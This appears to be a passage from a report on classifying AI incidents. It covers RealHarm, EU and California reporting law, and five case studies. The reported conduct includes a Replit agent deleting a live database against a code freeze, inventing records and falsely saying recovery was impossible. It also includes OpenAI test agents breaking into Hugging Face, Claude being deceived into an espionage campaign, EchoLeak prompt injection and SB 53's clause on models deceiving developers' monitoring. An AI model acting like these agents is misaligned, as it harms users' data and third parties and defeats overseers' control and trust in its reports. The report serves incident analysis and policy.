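Most schemes record harm to the public or to users. *RealHarm* (Le Jeune, Liu and colleagues, 2025) records it from the perspective of the company that deployed the system. The researchers reviewed more than 700 incidents from the AI Incident Database and other sources, but included only those that involved text-based systems and for which all or a large part of the exact conversation was public. This left 68 real conversations. Each is paired with a rewritten version in which the system behaves properly, so the dataset has 136 examples.

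| Question | Findings |
|---|---|
| What was the main harm to the company? | Reputation damage 87%, legal liability just over 10%, financial loss in two cases |
| What happened to the system? | No operational change 69%, patched 19%, shut down 12% |
| What was the cause? | Flaws in the model 76%, intentional abuse 15%, technical flaws 9% |

Le Jeune and colleagues conclude that the business risk is mainly reputational. Their method made this result almost inevitable, because the dataset includes only conversations that became public, and publicity is how a company's reputation suffers. If a fraudster talked a chatbot into fifty refunds and the company said nothing, the case would be missing. The researchers acknowledge this bias and advise against treating the dataset as a quantitative benchmark.

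The paper's severity scale has a related problem. An incident can rate "high" because major international media covered it, and the same coverage makes it easier to find. The 69% figure may also be too high, since a company can fix a chatbot without announcing it. The paper treats the shutdowns as a sign that companies respond badly to incidents, but switching off a chatbot that is giving dangerous advice may be the right response.

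The finding on money depends partly on a coding rule. When an incident caused several kinds of harm, Le Jeune and colleagues recorded only the one most critical to the business. One of the two financial cases is a factual error in a promotional video for Google's Bard chatbot, which the paper links to a $100 billion fall in the market value of Google's parent company. The error presumably hurt Google's reputation too, but the researchers counted it only as a financial loss. Some of the reputation cases may also have cost money. Recording every outcome would have avoided these omissions.

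Le Jeune and colleagues also deliberately left users out of these results. If a chatbot encouraged someone to hurt themselves, the main outcome would be recorded as damage to the company's reputation. That may be what an insurer or a board wants to know, but a regulator would need a separate entry for the person harmed.

### How the law uses outcomes

Lawmakers have to specify which incidents companies must report, and they mostly do so by outcome. The EU's AI Act defines a "serious incident" as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

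- death, or serious harm to someone's health;
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights;
- serious harm to property or the environment.

The definition requires harm to have occurred, so it leaves out near misses. It doesn't require anyone to know whether there was an attacker. The provider of a high-risk system must report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. Article 73 of the Act also sets final deadlines, which run from the day the provider (or, where applicable, the deployer) becomes aware of the incident. California's deadlines run from discovery.

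| Law | Event | Latest time for the report |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Serious disruption of critical infrastructure, or a widespread infringement of EU law protecting individuals | 2 days |
| EU AI Act | Death | 10 days |
| EU AI Act | Any other serious incident | 15 days |
| California's SB 53 | Critical safety incident with an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury | 24 hours |
| California's SB 53 | Any other critical safety incident | 15 days |

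Article 73 lets a provider send an incomplete first report and finish it later. The provider must then investigate, and tell the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Reporting before the investigation is complete makes sense because a death or a power cut is usually apparent before its cause.

It is less clear whether anyone has to report under Article 73 yet. The article was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed the main rules on high-risk systems, to December 2027 for stand-alone ones and August 2028 for those built into regulated products. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter as postponed and doesn't mention Article 73, which is in a different chapter. The reporting duty may therefore formally apply,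 but the postponed sections include the rules that determine which systems are high-risk, and without them it is unclear which providers the duty would cover.

The official guidance has also been slow. The Act required it by August 2025, but the European Commission was still seeking comments on a draft that September (*Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025).

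California's law, SB 53, has applied since 1 January 2026. It covers "frontier developers", meaning those who train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Sidhu and colleagues quote its definition of a "critical safety incident", which has four parts:

1. unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), or their alteration or theft, if it results in death or bodily injury;
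2. harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised;
3. loss of control of a model that causes death or bodily injury;
4. a model's use of deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

The fourth part covers deception by a model and does not require harm. The deception must happen outside an evaluation designed to provoke it and must demonstrate a materially increased catastrophic risk. If a model falsified its developer's monitoring logs during ordinary work, the developer might have to report it before anyone was harmed, but would not have to if the model did so in a test designed to provoke that behavior.

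Deceptive conduct fits the outcome facet badly. A false log entry is an observable effect, but calling it deception requires interpreting the model's behaviour, and usually only the developer has the records to support that interpretation. California still has good reason to require reports of deceptive conduct, since waiting for harm would defeat their purpose. An incident record should list the altered log under "data or systems altered" and the judgement about deception under causes.

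The other three parts are hard to meet. An incident counts as a catastrophic risk if it kills at least 50 people, leads to theft or damage worth over $1 billion, or involves a chemical or biological weapon, according to CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026). The first part would not apply if thieves copied a model's weights but nobody had yet been hurt. Mondaq's *How GCs Can Get Ahead Of California's Transparency In Frontier Artificial Intelligence* warns that it is also unclear when the time limit starts, because the law doesn't define "discover". A developer that fails to report can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, at least if its annual revenue is above $500 million, according to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026).

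California may lower its threshold for reporting AI incidents. In September 2026, after agents from OpenAI and Anthropic broke into outside systems, Governor Gavin Newsom asked state agencies how to extend reporting to "a range of loss-of-control incidents". Their recommendations, announced in *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), include wider incident reporting and a power to order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, but were still proposals in November 2026. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on carrying out SB 53, also argues that California needs to ensure the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

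New York's RAISE Act applies from 2027. An earlier version set its threshold at the death or serious injury of at least 100 people, or $1 billion in damage, but Sidhu and colleagues report that the final text adopts California's definition. Illinois has also enacted a law that covers incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

The booking theft would probably fall outside all these AI laws, although data protection law might require a report. Mengesha and colleagues find that the existing duties don't cover the vast majority of AI deployments. They add that neither California nor New York requires the reports to be public, and that the EU has no mandate to combine or publish its reports. An incident could therefore be reported on time and never reach a public database.

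### Outcomes that nobody sees, or sees too late

Theft of data or models is the hardest outcome to observe, because the owner still has the original. In model extraction, an attacker sends a model a very large number of questions and uses the answers to build a copy. Each question may look like ordinary use, and only the provider can notice the pattern. Membership inference is even harder to detect. The attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular person's record was in its training data. Kiribuchi and colleagues give the example of a model trained on loan defaults, where merely being in the data reveals something private. The person affected would have no sign of the attack. The right entry for such cases is "none observed", with the observer and the date.

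Poisoning takes effect some time after the attack. Suppose a fraudster plants a false refund rule in the chatbot's memory in March, and the chatbot first follows it in June. In April, a coder could record only "data altered", and only if someone had found the rule. In June, the coder would add "unauthorised action taken" and "money lost" to the same record, with their dates.

When criminals exploit a weakness after it is published, the disclosure and the theft are separate events. Kumar and colleagues give the later exploitation its own record only if it has a distinct source and raises a separate question about whether harm occurred.

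Near misses don't fit the working list. If a clerk stops a huge refund to a fraudster, no money is lost, but "no effect beyond a demonstration" would be wrong because the fraudster was not demonstrating anything. AIR has the same problem if a user looks only at whether harm was realised, because its 23 unsuccessful attempts and near misses then can't be distinguished from its 280 disclosures and demonstrations. The simplest solution is to add an eighth entry, "stopped before harm", and note who or what stopped the incident. That note may be the most useful part of the record because it identifies a safeguard that worked.

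### The same outcome from different attacks

A more basic objection, which also applies to categories of harm, is that an engineer can't tell from the outcome alone what to fix. Kiribuchi and colleagues provide a table for tracing an impact back to the attacks that could have caused it, and it lists more than one attack for several impacts.

| Impact | Attacks that could cause it |
|---|---|
| The model leaks | Repeated questions; Rowhammer, which corrupts data in a computer's physical memory |
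| The model malfunctions | Poisoned training data; a specially altered input; Rowhammer |
| The wider system is compromised | Prompt injection; harmful code inside a model file |

To prevent someone from copying a model through repeated questions, a provider can give less detailed answers and watch for unusual patterns of use, but neither measure would stop an attacker with access to the machine's memory. The table also leaves out some possibilities. It lists only one family of attacks for leaked training data, while a longer table in the same guide adds data poisoning, model poisoning and malicious fine-tuning.

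RealHarm provides a similar example for reputation damage. Le Jeune and colleagues ran the 68 conversations through ten moderation systems, which filter unsafe content. OpenAI's flagged only 8. Misinformation was the most common problem in the dataset, and a filter that looks for abuse can't detect an invented refund policy without a reliable source to check it against. A company that bought such a filter to protect its reputation would still be exposed to the most common cause of damage.

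These objections are decisive against a scheme that records only outcomes. They are much weaker if outcome is one facet among several, since the coder can also record the technique and the connections and search by any combination. RealHarm's results show the benefit of recording more than one facet. "Interaction disconnect", where a chatbot loses track of the conversation, and "operational disruption", where a user manipulates it into breaking its rules, each account for about 10% of incidents, but the severity field shows that they differ. The first usually has little effect on the company, while the second more often has a medium or high one.

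Causal analysis is still necessary, but it can come later. On the first day, the airline could record "data disclosed, 400 passengers, confirmed from the database log" and warn those passengers. It could add the technique a month later, or leave it "unknown" if the investigation failed, and the first entry would still be correct. However, investigators cannot infer an unnoticed outcome from the other facets. If the thief had copied the bookings without leaving a trace, a complete list of the chatbot's tools and permissions would show only that the theft was possible.

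## Five incidents classified three ways

The five incidents below are real, so the evidence for them is less complete than for the airline's invented ones. They cover every way an AI system can be involved in an attack or a failure, except through a person acting on bad output. No published source appears to have classified all five by attack technique, by risk category and by deployment, connection and outcome, so the classifications are this report's own.

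### EchoLeak in Microsoft 365 Copilot

Researchers at Aim Security, an AI security company, found EchoLeak, a vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot, in January 2025 and reported it privately to Microsoft. Reddy and Gujral's *EchoLeak* (2025) dates Microsoft's full fix to May and the public announcement to 11 June. An attacker could email hidden instructions to an employee, and Copilot might follow them when the employee later asked about a related subject. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the information at risk included the employee's email, stored files and Teams chats.

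Microsoft reported that nobody had exploited the weakness in the wild. BleepingComputer's *Zero-click AI data leak flaw uncovered in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (2025) makes the slightly stronger claim that the flaw therefore affected no customers. Reddy and Gujral describe an attack that a victim would have been unlikely to notice, so a lack of complaints is little evidence that nobody used it. But Microsoft runs the service and is better placed than any customer to look for signs of misuse, so "None known, according to Microsoft" seems a fair entry.

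Reddy and Gujral introduce EchoLeak as the first known case of prompt injection "being weaponized to cause concrete data exfiltration" in a production system. A coder who read only the opening pages of their paper could easily record a theft. Later, they write that coordinated disclosure "prevented harm". The two statements are compatible only if the data that got out was part of the researchers' own demonstration.

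### The database that a Replit agent deleted

In July 2025 Jason Lemkin, the founder of SaaStr, which runs an online community and events for entrepreneurs, was using Replit's coding agent to build software. On 18 July he posted that the agent had deleted "our entire database" during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the code. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed in a post reproduced by SFist (2025), a San Francisco news site, that the agent had "deleted data from the production database", meaning the live one. The customer and the supplier had opposite interests, so their agreement is good evidence that the agent deleted live data.

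The agent's output also wrongly stated that the data could not be restored. Fortune (2025) reports that Lemkin recovered it manually. An entry in the OECD's automated monitor, which collects AI incidents from the news, refers to "permanent data loss" in an explanation marked as AI-generated (*Replit AI Coding Tool Deletes Live Production Database and Fakes Data*, 2025). The outcome should be classified as "data destroyed, later recovered" because Fortune's account is more specific and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1152* also describes the recovery as delayed rather than impossible.

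According to news reports, the agent also produced fake data, including records of about 4,000 nonexistent people. The OECD entry calls this an attempt to cover up the error, and SFist quotes output in which the agent wrote that it "panicked". Neither is good evidence of why the deletion happened, because a language model can write a convincing confession whatever the real cause was. The outcome field should include the false records and the false statement about recovery, but not "panic" or "cover-up", which are interpretations.

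### The espionage campaign that used Claude

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes an operation the company detected in mid-September 2025 and attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, against roughly 30 technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Its operators told Claude they worked for legitimate security firms and were testing defences. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions, banned the accounts it found, and notified the authorities and some of the organisations affected.

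Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80 to 90% of the tactical work, but that figure depends on what counts as work. In one of the report's examples, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a weakness, while a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the attack. Measured by time, the human share in that example was between about 1% and 14%. People's decisions are more useful for classification than their share of the work. They chose the targets, approved the move from scouting to attack, authorised the use of stolen passwords and decided what data to take.

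Most of what is publicly known comes from Anthropic, which sells Claude and uses the report to recommend AI for cyber defence. Anthropic acknowledges that it can see only how the attackers used Claude, and that Claude often exaggerated or invented results. Claude's records of a successful theft are therefore weak evidence, and the confirmed intrusions deserve more trust than the rest of the account. The monitor's entry, OECD's *Chinese State-Sponsored Hackers Use Anthropic's Claude AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2025), mentions that some experts are sceptical. Its AI-generated explanation confuses the number of targets with the number of victims when it states that the group "successfully infiltrated about 30 entities".

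### LiteLLM and Hugging Face

The remaining two incidents are classified only in outline. LiteLLM is a free software package that lets a program send requests to language models from many companies. In 2026 attackers compromised the package, and the compromise reportedly affected Mercor, a company that recruits people to help train AI models. This was an ordinary supply-chain attack, in which the attacker tampers with something the victim installs. The package was part of AI systems, but the same method works on software unrelated to AI.

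In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into the model-sharing site Hugging Face. OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents had probably carried out the attack, according to *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026). *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026), by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part.

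### The codings

The first three rows of the table classify the incidents by attack, the next three by risk or harm, and the last nine by deployment, connection and outcome. "Unknown" marks a fact that the accounts above don't establish. "No attacker" means that the row doesn't apply to that incident. A dash marks a cell that this outline coding doesn't cover, though the information may still be in the public record.

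| Question | EchoLeak | Replit | Espionage campaign | LiteLLM | Hugging Face |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack: who | Researchers | No attacker | A state-sponsored group, according to Anthropic | — | No human attacker |
| Attack: main technique | Indirect prompt injection | No attacker | Deceiving Claude, then ordinary intrusion | Supply-chain compromise | — |
| Attack: objective | Demonstrate data theft | No attacker | Espionage | — | Contestable |
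| Risk: OWASP's list for agents | Goal hijack | Rogue agents | Rogue agents | Supply chain vulnerabilities | Rogue agents |
| Risk: MIT domain | Privacy and security | AI system safety, failures and limitations | Malicious actors and misuse | Privacy and security | AI system safety, failures and limitations |
| Risk: OECD harm type | None documented | Economic or property; reputational | Economic or property | — | — |
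| Deployment: setting | Test of a live product | Development work with live data | Live attack | — | Test |
| Deployment: who gave it input | An employee, and anyone who could email them | The customer | The attackers | — | — |
| Deployment: autonomy | Assistant | Semi-autonomous | Semi-autonomous | — | At least semi-autonomous |
| Connection: could read | Email, files and chats | Unknown | Databases and systems at breached organisations | — | — |
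| Connection: could change or send | At least: send data outside | At least: delete live data | Run commands and copy data out | — | At least: enter Hugging Face's systems |
| Connection: whose access | The employee's | Unknown | Stolen accounts | — | — |
| Outcome: effect | None beyond a demonstration | Data destroyed, later recovered | Data disclosed | Software altered | Unauthorised action taken |
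| Outcome: party affected | None known | SaaStr | Unknown | Mercor, reportedly | Hugging Face |
| Outcome: who established it | Aim Security and Microsoft | The customer and Replit | Anthropic | — | OpenAI and METR |

### The contestable entries

Assigning a single risk category simplifies EchoLeak more than any other incident in the table. Reddy and Gujral matched each step of the attack to OWASP's 2023 list for language-model applications and used at least five of its ten entries: prompt injection, excessive agency, insecure output handling, sensitive information disclosure and overreliance. The table classifies EchoLeak as "goal hijack", from OWASP's separate list for agents, because the hidden text redirected Copilot and the other steps depended on that redirection.

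The official labels for EchoLeak have also changed. Vulnerability records usually include a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration, a catalogue of types of software flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a copy of the record held by Spain's national cybersecurity institute, lists the code for command injection. The copy at GCVE, another vulnerability database, includes a February 2026 update by Microsoft and lists the code for injection in general. Both copies describe the same flaw, which Microsoft had fixed in May 2025.

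Kumar and colleagues wrote rules for the minimum evidence a coder needs to assign each entry in OWASP's list for agents. "Tool misuse" requires an agent to use a legitimate tool unsafely while staying within its privileges. "Rogue agents" covers harmful or deceptive behaviour outside the agent's intended function or authorised scope. The Replit deletion could satisfy either rule, since the agent evidently had technical permission to delete the data but Lemkin had told it to change nothing. The table classifies the deletion under "rogue agents", on the view that an explicit instruction limits an agent's authorised scope. A coder who takes scope to mean whatever the software permits would choose "tool misuse". The registry's practice would allow a coder to record both and mark one as primary. Of its 451 records within the list's scope, 350 have more than one code.

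The same rule for rogue agents explicitly includes agents that an adversary operates, so the espionage campaign counts as a rogue agent incident. This may surprise readers, because Claude did more or less what its users asked.

Masad's phrase "in development" suggests that the Replit agent was not meant to be working on the live system. A coder would enter "development" if classifying by the intended setting, but "live" if classifying by whether real data was at stake. The table records both because the incident consisted of the mismatch between the intended setting and the actual one.

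The "semi-autonomous" label is debatable for the espionage campaign because people had to approve the most important steps, which resembles an approval-gated copilot. But the registry codes the highest level of independence shown in an event, and Claude took many consequential actions between approvals, such as testing stolen passwords across a network. A similar argument supports "at least semi-autonomous" for OpenAI's agents.

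The campaign was an AI security incident in the narrow sense only if deceiving Claude about the purpose of its work counts as damage to the integrity of an AI system. Otherwise, Claude was only a tool, and the security incidents took place at the organisations whose data the group stole. There is a reasonable case for including the campaign, because the operators had to get around Claude's training before they could use it. But the narrow definition sets no threshold for how much manipulation is enough.

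A coder could object to putting the LiteLLM case in any AI category. It falls under "Privacy and security" because MIT's domain includes attacks on AI systems, and the package was a component of such systems. If the attackers wanted only ordinary passwords, the case might fit better in a general database of computer crime.

The objective of the Hugging Face break-in is open to dispute for a different reason. METR concluded that the attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the evaluation's scoring system worked, but coders may disagree about whether an agent has a purpose at all. They would still record the same effect.

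### Counting the blanks

The last two incidents are described only in outline, so this count of empty cells covers the first three. The attack questions have three empty cells out of nine, the risk questions have none out of nine, and the questions about deployment, connection and outcome have three out of 27. If "at least" entries also count as empty, the three out of 27 becomes five.

The cells are empty for different reasons. The three under "attack" are all for the Replit incident, and no investigation could fill them because there was no attacker. Replit could presumably fill its two blanks under "connection" in a few minutes by publishing the agent's permissions. The third blank under "connection" is the identity of the espionage victims, which Anthropic and any victims it notified know but have good reasons to keep private.

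The risk categories have no blanks partly because a coder needs only a rough idea of an incident to choose one such as "malicious actors and misuse". Connection has few unknowns because these three incidents are unusually well documented. Each has an account from someone directly involved, and EchoLeak has an academic paper devoted to it. A random sample of incidents from the news would have many more unknowns.

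### Which incidents end up together

No two of the incidents share a main technique. Hidden text, deception of a model and a tampered package are different methods, and the Replit incident has no technique to compare. The espionage campaign and the Hugging Face break-in might share some later steps, since both involved getting into other people's computers.

OWASP's list for agents groups Replit, the espionage campaign and Hugging Face as "rogue agents". Replit was an accident during software development, the espionage campaign was a deliberate crime, and in the Hugging Face incident agents exceeded their limits during a test. The label is correct under OWASP's rule, but the incidents have little in common beyond an agent that did harm. MIT's domains improve on this by separating the crime from the other two. But they group EchoLeak and LiteLLM under "privacy and security", although filtering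 Copilot's email would do nothing about a tampered package like LiteLLM's.

The OECD's harm labels also pair Replit with the espionage campaign. Both have "economic or property" harm, so a search for that label would return an accidental deletion, which the customer reversed, alongside the theft of government and company data. The monitor's label for what the AI system was doing doesn't help much to distinguish them, because both entries have "content generation", which doesn't describe deleting a database or breaking into a network well.

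The Replit and OpenAI incidents are the most informative pair when classified by deployment and connection. The Replit agent was working in development but could reach live data, and OpenAI's agents were in a test but reached a real company. In both cases, the people responsible had intended the work to stay where mistakes would not affect outsiders or live systems, but the agents had access beyond that setting. Replit's remedy closely matches this description. According to Fortune, the company began automatically separating development databases from live ones, improved its system for restoring data and added a planning-only mode for the agent.

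MIT's domains also group Replit and Hugging Face together, but without showing why. The AI Incident Database automatically labels Replit with the subdomain "lack of capability or robustness". An engineer who took that literally might ask for a more capable model, which could still delete the wrong database if it had the same permissions.

### What a defender would learn

If the airline's security team used the table to decide what to fix, the useful entry for the Replit case would be "at least: delete live data", not the technique rows. The team could check whether any of its own agents can delete live data, and remove that access where the work doesn't require it.

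For the espionage campaign, the attack rows are much more useful than the others. The deployment and connection fields describe a system that the attackers ran, so a targeted bank or chemical company could not have changed Claude's settings or removed its tools. It can, however, look for the attack in its own network. Anthropic reports that the group relied overwhelmingly on common tools, such as network scanners and password crackers, and that Claude tested stolen passwords on one internal system after another. ATT&CK lists each of these actions, with advice on which records would reveal it. The speed of the requests, which peaked at several per second, may be another clue.

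The LiteLLM incident is similar. Once a company knows that attackers tampered with a package, it can check whether it installed an affected version and replace any passwords the package could have read. The first hour's work is much the same whether the company used LiteLLM for a chatbot or for sorting job applications. The connection facet becomes useful afterwards, when the company has to work out which passwords the package could have read.

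EchoLeak should be classified by both technique and connection. The technique shows that hidden text in an email can act as an instruction, so every assistant that reads outside mail needs checking. The connection fields show which of those assistants to check first. Pustozerova and colleagues group EchoLeak with ShareLeak, a later vulnerability in Microsoft's Copilot Studio, because both concern the data an agent reads. They put a GitHub Copilot flaw in a separate group because it concerns the tools an agent uses. The distinction helps a defender decide whether to restrict what goes into an assistant or what it can do.

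### What a regulator would learn

A regulator has to decide which incidents matter most and who should report them. Classifying incidents by outcome helps with the first decision. EchoLeak had no known victim, Replit affected one company and its users, and the espionage campaign had several victims, some of them possibly government agencies. Classifying by technique doesn't rank the incidents this way, and classifying by risk category barely does, since "rogue agents" covers both the Replit deletion and the espionage campaign.

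Mistakes in the outcome field could therefore have legal consequences. If a law requires companies to report serious harm to property, the Replit incident might qualify if it is recorded as "permanent data loss", but would not if it is recorded as a deletion that the customer reversed. The regulator would need to know the date of each outcome and who established it, because the early reports were wrong about whether the data could be recovered.

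It is harder to decide who should report. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that security reporting outside AI assumes a simple case, where a malicious actor exploits a system and its operator is the victim. EchoLeak would have fitted that pattern if anyone had exploited it. In the espionage campaign, the attackers were themselves operating the AI system, so the AI Incident Database's *GTG-1002* entry lists the group as the "deployer". For the Replit incident, the database lists the supplier and several general descriptions of its product as having "developed and deployed" the system, and it lists SaaStr among those harmed.

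Both entries are defensible, but a rule requiring deployers to report incidents would put the duty on Replit in one case and on a group of spies in the other. For the espionage campaign, the duty would have to fall on the provider, which detected the activity, or on the organisations that lost data. A regulator could see this from the fields for input and for who established the outcome, but not from the label "Malicious actors and misuse".

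### What a researcher would learn

A researcher studying accidental deletions might want other cases like Replit's. The database's editors link the Replit incident to one from the same month, in which Google's Gemini command-line tool reportedly deleted a user's files after misreading a sequence of commands. The database also suggests similar incidents automatically by comparing their text. For Replit, it lists a photo service that labelled Black people as gorillas, a security robot that fell into a fountain, and YouTube's mistaken ban of a chess channel. A search for "at least: delete data" with "no attacker" would find the Gemini case and exclude the other three.

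Someone studying prompt injection would do better to search by technique, which would return only EchoLeak from these five. They would then need the outcome field to see that nobody is known to have been harmed by it. The AI Incident Database has a copy of BleepingComputer's article on EchoLeak but doesn't appear to have attached it to an incident. A study based on its incidents might therefore miss the case, while one based on Kumar and colleagues' registry would include it as a demonstration.

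Researchers who count incidents also have to choose a unit. The AI Incident Database lists the espionage campaign as one incident with 34 reports. The campaign had about 30 targets and a handful of confirmed intrusions, so it could add one, about five or about 30 to a total. The registry's rule gives a campaign one record however many victims it has. Under that rule, the Hugging Face break-in, which involved about 700 agents, would count once, the same as the deletion of a single company's database.

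## How the AI Incident Database and other collections classify in practice

The AI Incident Database records reports and incidents separately. A report is a source document, such as a news story, a court filing or a company's statement. An incident is an editor's short summary of one event, with one or more reports attached as evidence. The reports attached to the espionage campaign include articles that question Anthropic's account as well as articles that repeat it.

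### How a report becomes an incident

Anyone can submit a report to the AI Incident Database. By 2024 it had 96 named submitters and reports from about 1,200 web domains (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). An editor decides whether each report describes an event already in the database, a new event, or nothing that qualifies. The current rules, which date from 1 October 2026, are in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026).

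Suppose a newspaper reports the booking theft, the airline confirms it a week later, and a passenger sues the following spring. The editors would attach all three documents to one incident, because a lawsuit or a regulator's response belongs with the event that led to it. They would write a title and a description of about 500 characters, choose a date, and fill in four fields: the developer, the deployer, whoever was harmed, and the systems involved.

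None of those fields records the hidden text that fooled the chatbot or the permissions that let it read every booking. An editor could mention both in the description, but users could then find them only through a text search. The deployer field also covers anyone who intentionally used the system, so the airline and the thief could both appear in it.

### What the editors accept

Atherton and McGregor give editors five questions:

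1. Is there a specific event?
2. Can the editor identify an AI system, even if the exact model is unknown?
3. Did the system help cause the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible chain of events that nearly led to it?
5. Does at least one source support the essential facts?

For the third question, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI system.

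Under these rules, an unexploited vulnerability or a researcher's demonstration is usually an "issue", not an incident. That probably explains why the database has an article about EchoLeak but apparently no incident record for it.

A failed attack can count as near harm if it had a real target and something outside the system stopped it, as when a bank employee interrupts a transfer to a fraudster who has cloned a relative's voice. If a robot detects its own dangerous movement and shuts down, such a case usually doesn't qualify, because a built-in safeguard worked as designed.

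The clerk who stops the chatbot's huge refund is a harder case for the editors. Their definition of an AI system can include human operators and workflows, so a clerk whose approval the airline requires could be part of the system, and the case would not qualify. It would qualify if the clerk only happened to notice the refund, because the clerk would then be outside the system. The rule keeps blocked attempts from filling the database, but it also leaves out many safeguards that worked, which other airlines might want to copy.

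Ordinary security failures are out of scope unless AI helped cause the harm. The editors would not accept a case where a company leaked data it had collected for training AI because of a badly set password rule. The LiteLLM compromise is close to this boundary, since the package was part of AI systems but the attack didn't depend on AI.

Outages count only if they have serious consequences, such as interrupting emergency care. Thousands of complaints that a chatbot is down are not enough. This rule makes sense for a database of harm, but it makes attacks on availability much less likely to appear than attacks on confidentiality or integrity.

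The guide describes misuse, failure and security as three overlapping ways to look at an incident, not as types of record. Two incidents on the AI Incident Database's front page, *Welcome to the Artificial Intelligence Incident Database*, in September 2026 show why they overlap. Police officers in California and Kansas used a number-plate reading system to track women they had relationships with. The officers misused a system that worked, but they also obtained information they had no right to look up, which is a loss of confidentiality. An editor doesn't have to choose between the two descriptions, but a user can't filter the database's own fields by either one.

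### Issues and variants

McGregor, Paeth and Lam (2022) explain in *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* that the database added the category "issue" because its review queue had filled up with reports of risks that had not yet produced an event. An issue is harm that has not yet happened or that nobody has detected. Paeth and colleagues planned to align the term with the OECD's "hazard", but the 2026 guide still uses "issue".

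A variant is a separate incident that involves the same system, similar causes and similar harm. If a second thief used the same hidden text on the airline's chatbot a month later, that would be a variant of the first theft. Editors can still record an event as a full incident if calling it a variant would hide a different victim, place or response. Thefts from three airlines that bought the same chatbot could therefore appear as one incident with two variants or as three incidents.

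The test for a variant also requires the editor to know the cause. If the news stories don't explain how the second thief got in, the guide recommends linking the two incidents as "related". Someone who wants every case of the same attack has to check both kinds of link.

### How much of the database has labels

The exact number of incidents is uncertain. Bieringer and colleagues report more than 1,500 entries as of July 2026. The highest incident number on the front page on 21 September was 1697, but this overstates the total because editors retire numbers when they merge duplicates.

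The AI Incident Database's *RAIC AIID Taxonomy Policy* (2025) governs which new taxonomies the database admits. The three taxonomies the database already hosts cover very different numbers of incidents.

| Taxonomy | Who assigned the labels | Incidents with labels |
|---|---|---|
| CSET | Two people independently, followed by peer review | 214 in September 2024, or "nearly 300" according to CSET |
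| GMF | People with technical expertise, working from the reports | 188 in September 2024 |
| MIT | An automated process | 988 in July 2026 |

The AI Incident Database's *CSETv1_Annotator-1*, a page that shows one coder's labels separately, describes CSET's procedure. CSET worked on the project from June 2022 to June 2024. Its higher total may include labels that the database had not published. The figure for MIT comes from the database's page on that taxonomy, *MIT*.

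If the database has at least 1,500 incidents, MIT's labels cover at most about 66% of them, CSET's at most about 20%, and GMF's at most about 13%, unless coders have added many GMF labels since 2024. CSET stopped labeling before most of the recent incidents with AI agents, so a search for its "financial loss" label can't return the Replit deletion or anything else that happened after that.

If an incident has no GMF label, either nobody has coded it or GMF doesn't apply to it. GMF covers technical failures, and as Paeth and colleagues point out, a deepfake generator that works as designed has no technical failure to record. Many incidents with an attacker are therefore outside GMF's scope.

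The database's own fields have a similar problem. The guide discourages "Unknown" entries because they clutter the lists and distort totals, so if an editor can't identify even the type of developer, the field has no named developer. A researcher then can't tell whether the editor looked for the information and failed to find it. The guide's rules also apply mainly to new incidents. Someone who edits an old record for another reason doesn't have to research the systems involved, so a search by system may miss older cases.

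### Cases that editors find hard

Drawing on seven years of work on the database, Paeth and colleagues describe four kinds of incident that are difficult to record. One kind has no clear beginning or end. An example is the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the authorities wrongly accused families of fraud, partly because of a discriminatory algorithm. It is unclear when the faulty part of the system was first used, and the harm continued long after the accusations because many children went into foster care. The scandal could also count as one incident or as a separate incident for each family.

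Poisoning attacks raise a similar question about dates. For example, the false refund rule was planted in March, but the chatbot first followed it in June. The guide's first choice is the date of the harmful event and its second is the date when harm first occurred, so an editor would probably choose June. A security team trying to find out how long the fraudster had access would care more about March.

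Repeated failures are another problem. Paeth and colleagues give the example of an investigation that grouped several car accidents without the technical details needed to tell them apart. A language model with millions of users can harm thousands of people even if it rarely makes mistakes. Hidden text that works on every copy of an email assistant could also harm thousands, and few of the victims would appear in the news.

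The database also includes incidents in which harm is spread across a society, with no obvious individual victim. In one, YouTube's recommendation system allegedly showed more election-fraud content to people who already doubted an election. Such incidents are hard to compare with a crash or a theft.

Finally, some facts are unavailable or permanently lost. The database relies mostly on public sources, which rarely describe a system's settings, and the operator's logs may be incomplete, altered or destroyed. Paeth and colleagues conclude that even mandatory reporting would leave gaps. These gaps are likely to be worse for security incidents than for accidents, because an attacker has a reason to delete the evidence.

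### The OECD monitor and attacks on AI

The OECD's automated monitor is about ten times the size of the AI Incident Database, with more than 16,600 entries in July 2026 according to Bieringer and colleagues. Its entries include AI-generated summaries and explanations of why an event is an incident or a hazard, and it carries a warning not to treat them as the OECD's official views.

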